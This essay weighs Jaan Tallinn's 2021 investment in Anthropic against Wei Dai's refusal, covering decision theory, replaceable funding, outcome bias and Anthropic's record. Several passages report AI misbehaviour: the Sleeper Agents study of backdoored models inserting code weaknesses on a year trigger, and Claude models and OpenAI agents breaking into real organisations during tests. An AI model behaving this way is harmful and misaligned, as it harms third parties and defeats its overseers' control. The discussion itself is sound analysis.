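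The defence that someone else would have invested has a weakness when the replacements use it too. If ten scientists each accept weapons work only because the other nine would, the research continues because they all reason this way. None of them can stop it by refusing alone, but it would stop if they all rejected the defence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a way to think about such cases in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They propose that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a procedure that other people may also be following, and choose the output that gives the best result given that everyone following the procedure will produce it. Suppose a woman and her exact psychological twin must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets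 $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, defecting pays $1,000 more, so causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends it. But the twins reason identically and will make the same choice, so functional decision theory recommends cooperating.

Tallinn had this theory in mind when he accepted that people could fairly criticise him for investing in a technology he fears. He cited Dai's refusal as an example.

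Dai rejected that account of his refusal. His own updateless decision theory was a forerunner of functional decision theory, but he says he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and relies mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics instead. His best guess is that different people's decisions have very little correlation of the relevant kind. His worries about endorsement, bias and taking part did not depend on these decision theories.

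Tallinn apologised for misdescribing him and explained that he uses the theory's name loosely. He means that people should think about policies instead of single acts, and ask how a policy would work for everyone in their reference class, the people whose decisions are correlated with theirs. He thought he and Dai plausibly shared a reference class. Dai replied that the reference class for a typical human decision was probably tiny, and might contain little more than copies of the same person in other possible universes. People differ in how much risk they tolerate, which ethical ideas they accept and how far they trust other people's intentions, and these differences affect their choices.

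Dai and Tallinn had similar fears and a similar opportunity in 2021 but made opposite choices, which supports Dai's view. Their decisions could still be partly correlated, and another participant suggested a version of the theory in which correlation comes in degrees.

Another participant thought functional decision theory could only help someone influence people who also believe in it. If Tallinn had abstained purely because of the theory, people who decide in the ordinary way would have had no reason to change their minds with him. Moskovitz's policy may resemble Tallinn's, but nothing public suggests that he bases his investments on this theory.

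### Who would have had to abstain together?

Even a perfectly coordinated refusal would have changed Anthropic's funding only if nobody else had filled the gap. Suppose the lead investor offers $50 million, others who reason as he does offer $40 million, and the remaining investors offer $34 million. Suppose also that the remaining investors could contribute up to $20 million more, and that like-minded people outside the round could contribute up to $60 million.

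| Who abstains | Money withheld | Money that others replace | Company raises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lead investor alone | $50 million | $50 million | $124 million |
| The lead and the like-minded investors in the round | $90 million | $80 million | $114 million |
| All like-minded people, inside and outside the round | $90 million | $20 million | $54 million |
| The same people, but venture firms would supply up to $100 million | $90 million | $90 million | $124 million |

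A joint refusal to invest does serious damage only if it includes the people who would have been replacements and venture firms are not interested. Tallinn says venture firms would have funded Anthropic. If so, a joint refusal would have left its budget unchanged, and he conceded more than he needed to. But the criticism is strong if his replacements would have been other rich people who feared AI. Reports that most venture firms refused to invest in 2021 make this more plausible than Tallinn allows.

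A joint refusal would also have required many people to go against prevailing opinion. The essay that prompted Tallinn's comments, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, describes broad support for the company among people concerned with safety, some of whom encouraged engineers to apply there. Suppose the round would have failed only if Tallinn and five others had all declined, and each of the five had an independent 30 per cent chance of declining. The chance that all five would have declined is about 0.2 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all five would have done so rises to 59 per cent.

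Tallinn could have improved those odds without an unusual decision theory, by calling the other investors and proposing that they all decline. If they had agreed, anyone who then invested might have been treating the rest unfairly, even if the money changed nothing. Glover was doubtful about this kind of unfairness. He thought that not voting, unlike no longer helping to push a car, doesn't make anyone else work harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), another set of course notes, argues in reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens no one. But there is no sign that investors had agreed to stay out in 2021, so Tallinn was not breaking an agreement by investing.

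Thinking about policies is easier to justify when one person makes similar choices repeatedly. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and then in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Even if reference classes are as small as Dai believes, these decisions have much in common. Suppose Tallinn backs ten new AI companies, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being one that would not have started without him. Each investment probably doesn't affect whether the company exists, but the policy has a 65 per cent chance of creating at least one extra competitor.

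Assessing a policy also means counting its benefits. If everyone who feared AI had refused to invest, they would have given up any influence they had over the founders and the money they might later have spent on safety. Someone choosing for everyone who reasons alike could therefore still choose to invest.

### Whether early investors deserve their gains

That someone else would have invested has little bearing on whether the profits are fair, because they would have received the same profits for doing the same thing. In his objection to Bostrom's open global investment proposal, Dai argued that legitimising extra influence over the future or very high returns for founders and early investors would be unfair and create bad incentives, because these people had raised the risk.

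Bostrom replied that what people earn elsewhere in the economy has little to do with whether they make catastrophe more or less likely, and he questioned whether AI needed a different standard. He suggested that critics could give people less moral praise instead of confiscating gains made under the existing rules, though he noted that the prevailing culture still seems to favour building more advanced AI. He also said governments could add a tax, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion or 1 per cent of GDP.

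Thresholds that high would not have affected Anthropic's first investors. One per cent of American GDP is more than $300 billion, about 20 times the estimated value of Tallinn's stake at the offering price. Bostrom meant the numbers only as illustrations, and a government could choose lower ones. But a tax on all large gains would treat people who raised the risk the same as people who lowered it. It would reduce inequality but do little to change the incentives that worry Dai.

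Another participant pointed to a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause. Hanson's formula for the damages is:

damages = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *H* is the harm to the victims. The law would set *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* counts how many of eight dangerous conditions contributed to the harm, such as a system improving itself, deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. Suppose an AI system causes $1 billion of harm and three conditions contribute to it. If *M* is $100 million and *F* is 2, the company owes $8.8 billion.

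Liability of this kind would make shares in reckless companies worth less from the start, so it could influence investors before any harm occurs. Taking away gains from 2021 can't change what anyone did then, and might frighten people away from funding useful technologies. But because nobody would collect damages after human extinction, liability works only if smaller accidents come first or insurers can price the danger.

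Giving the gains away would answer only part of Dai's objection, which was to the extra influence of Anthropic's founders as well as their profits. The founders' charitable pledge limits how much they can spend on themselves, but they will still have a large say in which causes receive the money.

His refusal similarly disadvantages people who share his scruples. Some AI researchers have argued that people with good aims could keep their share of influence over the future by copying the strategies harmful AI systems use to gain power, an idea known as strategy stealing. Dai offered his own dilemma as a counterexample, because people can't copy a strategy they think is unethical. If he had invested $100,000 and matched Forbes's estimate of Tallinn's return, his shares would have been worth about $26 million at the offering price, and he could have spent that money on reducing the danger.

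## Judging the decision before its effects are known

In 2025 Tallinn tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest in Anthropic, and wrote that he didn't see it "being obviously better". He added that the difference might be "still yet to reveal itself". His claim is modest because it would hold if that world were worse, if it were much the same, or if nobody could picture it clearly enough to compare.

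People who argue about the investment also mean different things by a "good decision". They may be asking whether it was reasonable given what Tallinn could know in 2021, whether its results have been good so far, or whether it will prove good once advanced AI has arrived and gone well or badly. The answers can differ, just as driving drunk is a bad decision even if the driver gets home safely.

### Outcome bias

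People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In one experiment in Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the man recovered, and in another he died. The students knew everything the doctor had known, and the odds were the same in both versions, but they rated the decision higher when the man survived. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings generally thought they shouldn't.

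Baron and Hershey similarly found that students judging gambles thought better of a person's reasoning when the option he had turned down would have paid badly. Tallinn's alternative was to stay out of Anthropic. Nobody can see what would have happened without his investment, so each side imagines its own outcome.

Outcome bias can make Tallinn's decision look better or worse than it was. His stake is worth 260 times what he paid, which makes him look shrewd and Dai look foolish, but a rising share price is not evidence that Anthropic has made anyone safer. Tallinn also looks reckless now that Anthropic's models are reported to have broken into other organisations' computers, which he could not have known about in 2021.

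Still, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey's students had all the doctor's information, whereas outsiders don't have Tallinn's. If Anthropic's leaders turn out to be careless, it becomes more likely that he missed or ignored warning signs in 2021. Dai formed his view from a private document of Amodei's, so some signs may have been available. This reasoning works only for things an investor could have foreseen. The founders' attitude to competition was partly visible in 2021, but the success of ChatGPT wasn't.

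### What an investor could have known in 2021

Some of the evidence in 2021 favoured Anthropic. Its founders had researched AI safety and had left OpenAI partly over the issue. OpenAI already had $1 billion from Microsoft and a working GPT-3, so a race was under way whether or not Anthropic took part.

The history of earlier AI companies was a reason not to invest. DeepMind and OpenAI had both started out talking about the dangers of AI, and both had become more commercial. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, says its founders did not want to listen to Tallinn and that he failed to influence them, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an Estonian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile. If Mallaby is right, Tallinn had already tried and failed to steer an AI company by investing in it. He may have had reason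 to expect more from Amodei, whom he had known for ten years.

According to NDTV Profit, Tallinn said in 2020 that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century. For an investor who believes that, even a small effect on the risk matters more than anything else about the investment. But an investor can believe it and still not know which decision would lower the risk.

Both men appear to have decided with some care. Tallinn first consulted two of the field's strongest pessimists, and Dai questioned the terms. But neither published a forecast at the time, such as a probability that Anthropic would release the most capable model on the market within five years. Such forecasts would now be the best evidence of how well each man reasoned.

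Memory is a poor guide to how likely an outcome seemed before it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely various endings had been. Those who had been told that a particular ending happened rated it as more likely than those who hadn't. Anyone who now says that Anthropic was obviously going to compete at the frontier or find investors may be making the same mistake.

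### Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad

Tallinn often speaks of "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. In April 2026 he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that such uncertainties "are everywhere" in AI safety. He said someone can be fairly sure of having an impact but much less sure that it will be positive. He added that much of the field's technical research had also helped make AI more capable.

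One example comes from Amodei's own work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others trained AI systems by having people choose which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

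Amodei had raised a similar possibility years earlier. In a conversation recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Tallinn compared AI safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that this whole way of thinking might be "completely off". According to ERR, he added that the actions they thought of as defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. Critics now make much the same argument about his company, Anthropic.

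Philosophers have raised a more general version of the problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who does a seemingly good deed by sparing a pregnant woman, who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act that affects who meets whom will change which people are born for the rest of history, and the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequences can't be the main thing that makes acts right or wrong, because people would then have almost no idea how to act.

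Hilary Greaves thought this too pessimistic about ordinary choices. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she pointed out that helping someone across a road might lead to a future tyrant's birth, but not helping might do so just as easily. When there is no reason to expect one more than the other, which she called simple cluelessness, a person can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. Complex cluelessness arises when there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving to a malaria charity saves lives, but it also changes the size of future populations, which might be good or bad in ways that people can partly reason about.

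Investing in Anthropic is like the malaria charity case, because there are specific reasons to think that a further AI company makes catastrophe more likely and that a careful one makes it less likely. These reasons don't cancel out just because the answer is unknown. Suppose Anthropic either lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points or raises it by 2. Being 60 per cent confident that it helps is defensible, and so is being 40 per cent confident, but the two lead to opposite decisions, because the expected effect is a 0.4-point reduction in risk at 60 per cent and a 0.4-point increase at 40 per cent.

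Tallinn's view that his money was replaceable does not remove the difficulty. The effect of one person's investment can be written as:

effect of investing = *p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the probability that Anthropic would not have started without this investor. *E* is the effect of the company existing, and *D* is the effect of this investor, rather than a replacement, holding the shares.

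Suppose Anthropic's existence does 10 units of harm, while having a patient investor instead of an impatient one does 1 unit of good. If *p* is 5 per cent, investing does 0.45 units of good overall. If *p* is 10 per cent, it does 0.1 units of harm. Few people could say with confidence whether their own *p* in 2021 was 5 or 10 per cent. If the company's existence did 10 units of good instead, investing would be worthwhile in both cases.

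Nobody can foresee the effects of abstaining either, so cluelessness doesn't favour Dai over Tallinn. But it weakens any defence or criticism that depends entirely on consequences. Dai's own reasons hold up fairly well, since a person doesn't need to predict how AI will develop to know that he doesn't want to take part in something or become biased.

### The race argument

Most of the disagreement about *E* is about competition. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides Anthropic's founding argument into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so companies that care about safety should be at the frontier. The second is that these companies will force rivals to improve by competing on safety, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Dubach thinks the first claim is holding up well, but the second conflicts with what the company has become.

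The first claim, that powerful AI is coming anyway, leaves out the timing. One more company pursuing it could still make it arrive sooner. This was Tallinn's worry when he told Semafor that creating Anthropic was "proliferation".

As an example of the harm an additional competitor can do, Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others, because people and ideas move between the companies and nobody stays far ahead. Tallinn himself had led Anthropic's first funding round.

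How much Anthropic is to blame for damaging Hassabis's plan depends on how close DeepMind's other rivals were. A company that is 12 months ahead of everyone can spend up to a year on safety and keep its lead, but only up to three months if a new rival is three months behind. A second rival at the same distance doesn't reduce that time further. OpenAI had been chasing DeepMind since 2015, so Anthropic probably did less damage to the plan than OpenAI had. The plan also depended on Hassabis and Google being willing to stop when the time came.

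Some defenders of frontier AI companies deny that a later start would have been safer. One of them argued on LessWrong that if nobody had scaled up language models until later, chips would have been more powerful by then. Progress would have been faster, leaving researchers less time with weak systems before strong ones arrived. The critic whose essay began the discussion answered that the race had drawn huge investment into chips. The defender accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought that an earlier start meant more gradual progress.

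The underlying disagreement is about whether safety research inside AI companies can succeed. The defender expects useful methods to come from people who work with the most capable models. The critic believes that no method could keep a fully autonomous AGI under control in the long run. If so, a careful company can't do much to make up for any speeding up of AI development it causes. But if the defender is right, keeping people who fear AI away from the frontier would leave the most important research to people who don't. A third participant agreed with the defender about where useful research comes from, but suspected that Anthropic was too focused on business success to resist the financial incentives he thought most likely to kill everyone.

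Tallinn described the race to Hsu as a trap, in which a company that slows down alone drops out while the others carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, disagrees with at least part of this. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that the race to AGI isn't a coordination failure, where everyone would prefer to slow down if the others did too. If the companies are in such a trap, each new competitor is one more party that has to agree before anyone can stop, and Anthropic's founding did real harm. If most of the companies would race ahead regardless, adding one more changes the speed less, but those companies will also be harder to shame into competing on safety.

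### The record since 2021

The main evidence about Anthropic's effect so far is set out below, with the step that connects each item to the company's existence.

| Possible benefits | Possible harms |
| --- | --- |
| **Safety research.** Anthropic pays researchers, gives them its own frontier models to study, and publishes much of the work. | **Another competitor.** Anthropic's founding gave the leading companies one more rival close behind them. |
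| **Holding back Claude in 2022.** Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to start a rush. | **Frontier releases.** Anthropic sells models as good as the best available, so rivals must answer with better ones. |
| **Safety policies.** Anthropic published a policy in 2023, and rivals then published similar ones. | **Dropping the pledge to pause.** Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, which makes it easier for rivals to weaken theirs. |
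| **Pauses and outside evaluators in 2026.** Anthropic paused some training and promised to let evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised the same. | **Break-ins during tests.** Models that Anthropic had trained broke into three real organisations. |

Much of the research would probably have happened somewhere, since several of the founders had been doing it at OpenAI, though some of it might have been smaller or later. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A university could have attempted this on a freely available model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result, since a company has less reason than a university to publish something so awkward. It is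 hard to say whether investors made any difference here, because a venture firm might have wanted more secrecy or welcomed the publicity.

The essay found no safety progress at Anthropic groundbreaking enough to justify how much its researchers had sped up AI. An early employee rejected the essay as one-sided and said many of its factual claims were wrong. He disagreed with it about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He said he knew a lot that was not public and would otherwise have "quit and spoken out years ago".

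The employee has seen far more of the company than its critics have, and he has told readers that neither his pay nor his pledged donations would be a reason to stay. But outsiders can't check what he knows, and employees who reached the opposite conclusion are less likely to still work there. The critic had to rely mostly on public information, said so, and offered to correct mistakes. The employee, short of time, named two sources he considered unreliable but did not go through the errors one by one. Readers of the exchange learn that a well-informed person disagrees with the essay, but they don't learn enough to decide who is right.

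Delaying Claude's release was a benefit only compared with releasing it at once, which investors might have insisted on. If Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no Claude to hold back. The delay is therefore one of the few effects that may have depended on who the investors were, though the founders could well have waited anyway. It also gained little time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

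The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The pledge would not have existed without Anthropic, so dropping it did not leave the world worse off than if the company had never existed, except by setting an example.

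The change is more useful as evidence about the founders. A week before the new policy took effect, Amodei admitted in an interview that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). This is roughly what Dai should have expected, since he doubted in 2021 that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough under pressure. Defenders can answer that a company protects nobody by stopping alone while its rivals catch up. That may be true, but it was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge. The early employee had written that he would quit over a severe or wilful violation of the policy. But a company that rewrites its policy has not violated it, so a condition like his may never be met.

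Rivals copied Anthropic's original policy to some extent. Anthropic published it in September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Anthropic shares the credit with the evaluation group now called METR, which had helped develop the idea, and with the British government, which had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, the others would probably have published something, though perhaps later and in vaguer terms. There is no public sign that the investors of 2021 asked for a policy.

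Of the events of 2026, the promises about evaluators best support the idea of a race to the top, because one company made a demanding promise and its main rival followed. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). It is not yet clear how much the evaluators will be able to examine and publish.

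The training pauses are weaker evidence that Anthropic's example influences other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, but after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the accident explains its decision better than Anthropic's example does.

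Unlike the other harms, the break-ins were Anthropic's own doing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that badly configured tests going back to April had let models reach real targets, and that a malicious software package from one test ran on 15 systems. Without Anthropic, these three organisations would not have been breached, though the attack on Hugging Face suggests that similar accidents would have happened elsewhere.

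An accident can also do some good by alarming people. Tallinn told Hsu that OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out tasks for their users, was probably "net positive" because it showed people what the latest models could do, while most of the risks would exist anyway. Someone could argue the same about break-ins that a company discloses, but alarm is only useful if somebody acts on it, and the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not agreed to take part.

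The frontier releases are harder to assess than the break-ins because their effect depends on other companies' decisions. OpenAI and Google would have kept releasing models without Anthropic, and ChatGPT came out before any public version of Claude. Anthropic can only have made them hurry more. People who were present when OpenAI and Google chose their release dates might know how much more, but few of them have spoken publicly.

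Most items in both columns depended on the first investors only if Anthropic would otherwise have gone unfunded. They therefore belong to *E* in the formula, and a low *p* shrinks the benefits and the harms in the same proportion. An investor who excuses the break-ins because someone else would have funded the company can't also take credit for the safety research. *D* includes only the differences he made to how the company behaved, and there are few candidates apart from the delay in 2022.

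### Tallinn's successive verdicts

Tallinn's most negative judgement came in April 2023, when he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He thought AI was advancing so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer keep it under control. Two years later he wrote that declining to invest would not obviously have been better.

These statements are compatible, because a plan can fail and still be no worse than doing nothing. In 2023 he thought careful investors had failed to steer AI companies, and in 2025 he was comparing his decision with the alternative.

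By the time of his interview with Hsu, Tallinn was a little more hopeful about Anthropic. The company had delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves, and hoped it would relieve some of the pressure on other companies. When Hsu asked whether he had helped cause the delay, Tallinn said he hadn't, at least not directly. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and that the company now moved so quickly that it was hard to follow from outside the Bay Area.

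He gave no verdict on the investment itself. The closest he came was to say that humanity would be "80% doomed or something" if he stopped all his work on AI risk and spent his time dancing. He won't give a figure for the actual world, for fear of making it come true, so his estimate can't show how much his work has achieved, let alone one investment.

That autumn, according to ERR, friends and colleagues said he still believed that an investor with no concern for safety would have taken his place. Over these years he has claimed less and less influence over Anthropic, and he now defends his investment with that argument and with what he can do with the money. Both are harder to disprove than a claim to have steered the company. He is also more believable than an investor who has only praised his own decision, because he readily admits that the steering failed.

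### What would count as evidence

Evidence in Tallinn's favor could still emerge. A 2021 email in which a venture firm offered to fund the whole round would show that his *p* was low. Internal documents from OpenAI or Google might show that they adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic giving up a profitable model because it was too dangerous, and its rivals doing the same.

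Anthropic has at least discussed stopping with job candidates. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask them how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Asking is easy, and a candidate who wants the job can guess the preferred answer. Stopping would be strong evidence of the company's commitment to safety because it would cost shareholders more than a trillion dollars.

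Dai's case would be stronger if documents showed that rivals had shortened their safety testing in response to a Claude release. It would also be stronger if Anthropic trained a model in conditions where its earlier policy would have required a pause, and the model then did serious damage. Early employees could also strengthen it by testifying that the investors' names had drawn them into an industry they would otherwise have avoided.

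People disagree about what some of this evidence would mean. A commenter on LessWrong suggested judging AI companies mainly by whether they push governments towards regulation, since no company can fix a badly regulated industry by sacrificing itself. By that standard, Amodei's public calls to slow down count for more than any single release. But Tallinn told Hsu that company leaders talk about the danger both because many of them believe in it and because doing so makes them more legitimate in the eyes of talented staff who believe in it. A law that restricted Anthropic and passed with its support would therefore be better evidence than an essay.

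Nobody will ever see how OpenAI would have behaved in 2023 without Anthropic as a competitor, or whether Amodei and his colleagues would have stayed there and restrained it. Historians can sometimes estimate what a policy changed by comparing similar countries or towns, but there is only one AI industry, and all the companies in it were reacting to one another.

### If there is a catastrophe, or none

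If AI kills or disempowers humanity, that won't by itself show that Tallinn was wrong to help build it, nor will a good outcome show that he was right.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20 per cent without Anthropic, and someone thinks the company is equally likely to lower or raise that risk. The table gives the probability she should assign to the company having lowered the risk, once she knows whether a catastrophe occurred.

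| What Anthropic might do to the 20% risk | After a catastrophe | After no catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower it to 18% or raise it to 22% | 45% | 51% |
| Lower it to 10% or raise it to 30% | 25% | 56% |

In the first row, she started at 50 per cent and has hardly moved. She expected survival on either view, so she learns almost nothing from it. She would learn more from a catastrophe, but only if she already thought that Anthropic had a large effect on the risk, and nobody might be alive to update the estimate.

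A catastrophe caused by Claude would count much more heavily against Tallinn's decision than one caused by a rival's model, but it would not be conclusive. Suppose Anthropic's example made its rivals careful enough to cut the danger from their models from 20 per cent to 13, while its own models added 5. The total would fall to about 18 per cent, and Anthropic's models would cause more than a quarter of the remaining catastrophes even though the company had reduced the overall risk. If no catastrophe comes, it may be because governments stepped in, because AI was easier to control than people feared, or because of luck.

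Anthropic's share price won't show whether investing was the right decision either. Rauno Miljand, who runs Tallinn's investment firm with him, has said that he would see either success or failure as a win. If Anthropic succeeds, he and Tallinn can use the proceeds for humanity's benefit. ERR reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* that a fall to zero would also be good news, because it would probably mean that humanity had not reached superintelligence and had gained some extra years. But the shares could also become worthless because a less careful company had built superintelligence first, and they could be at their most valuable when Anthropic loses control of a superintelligence it has built.
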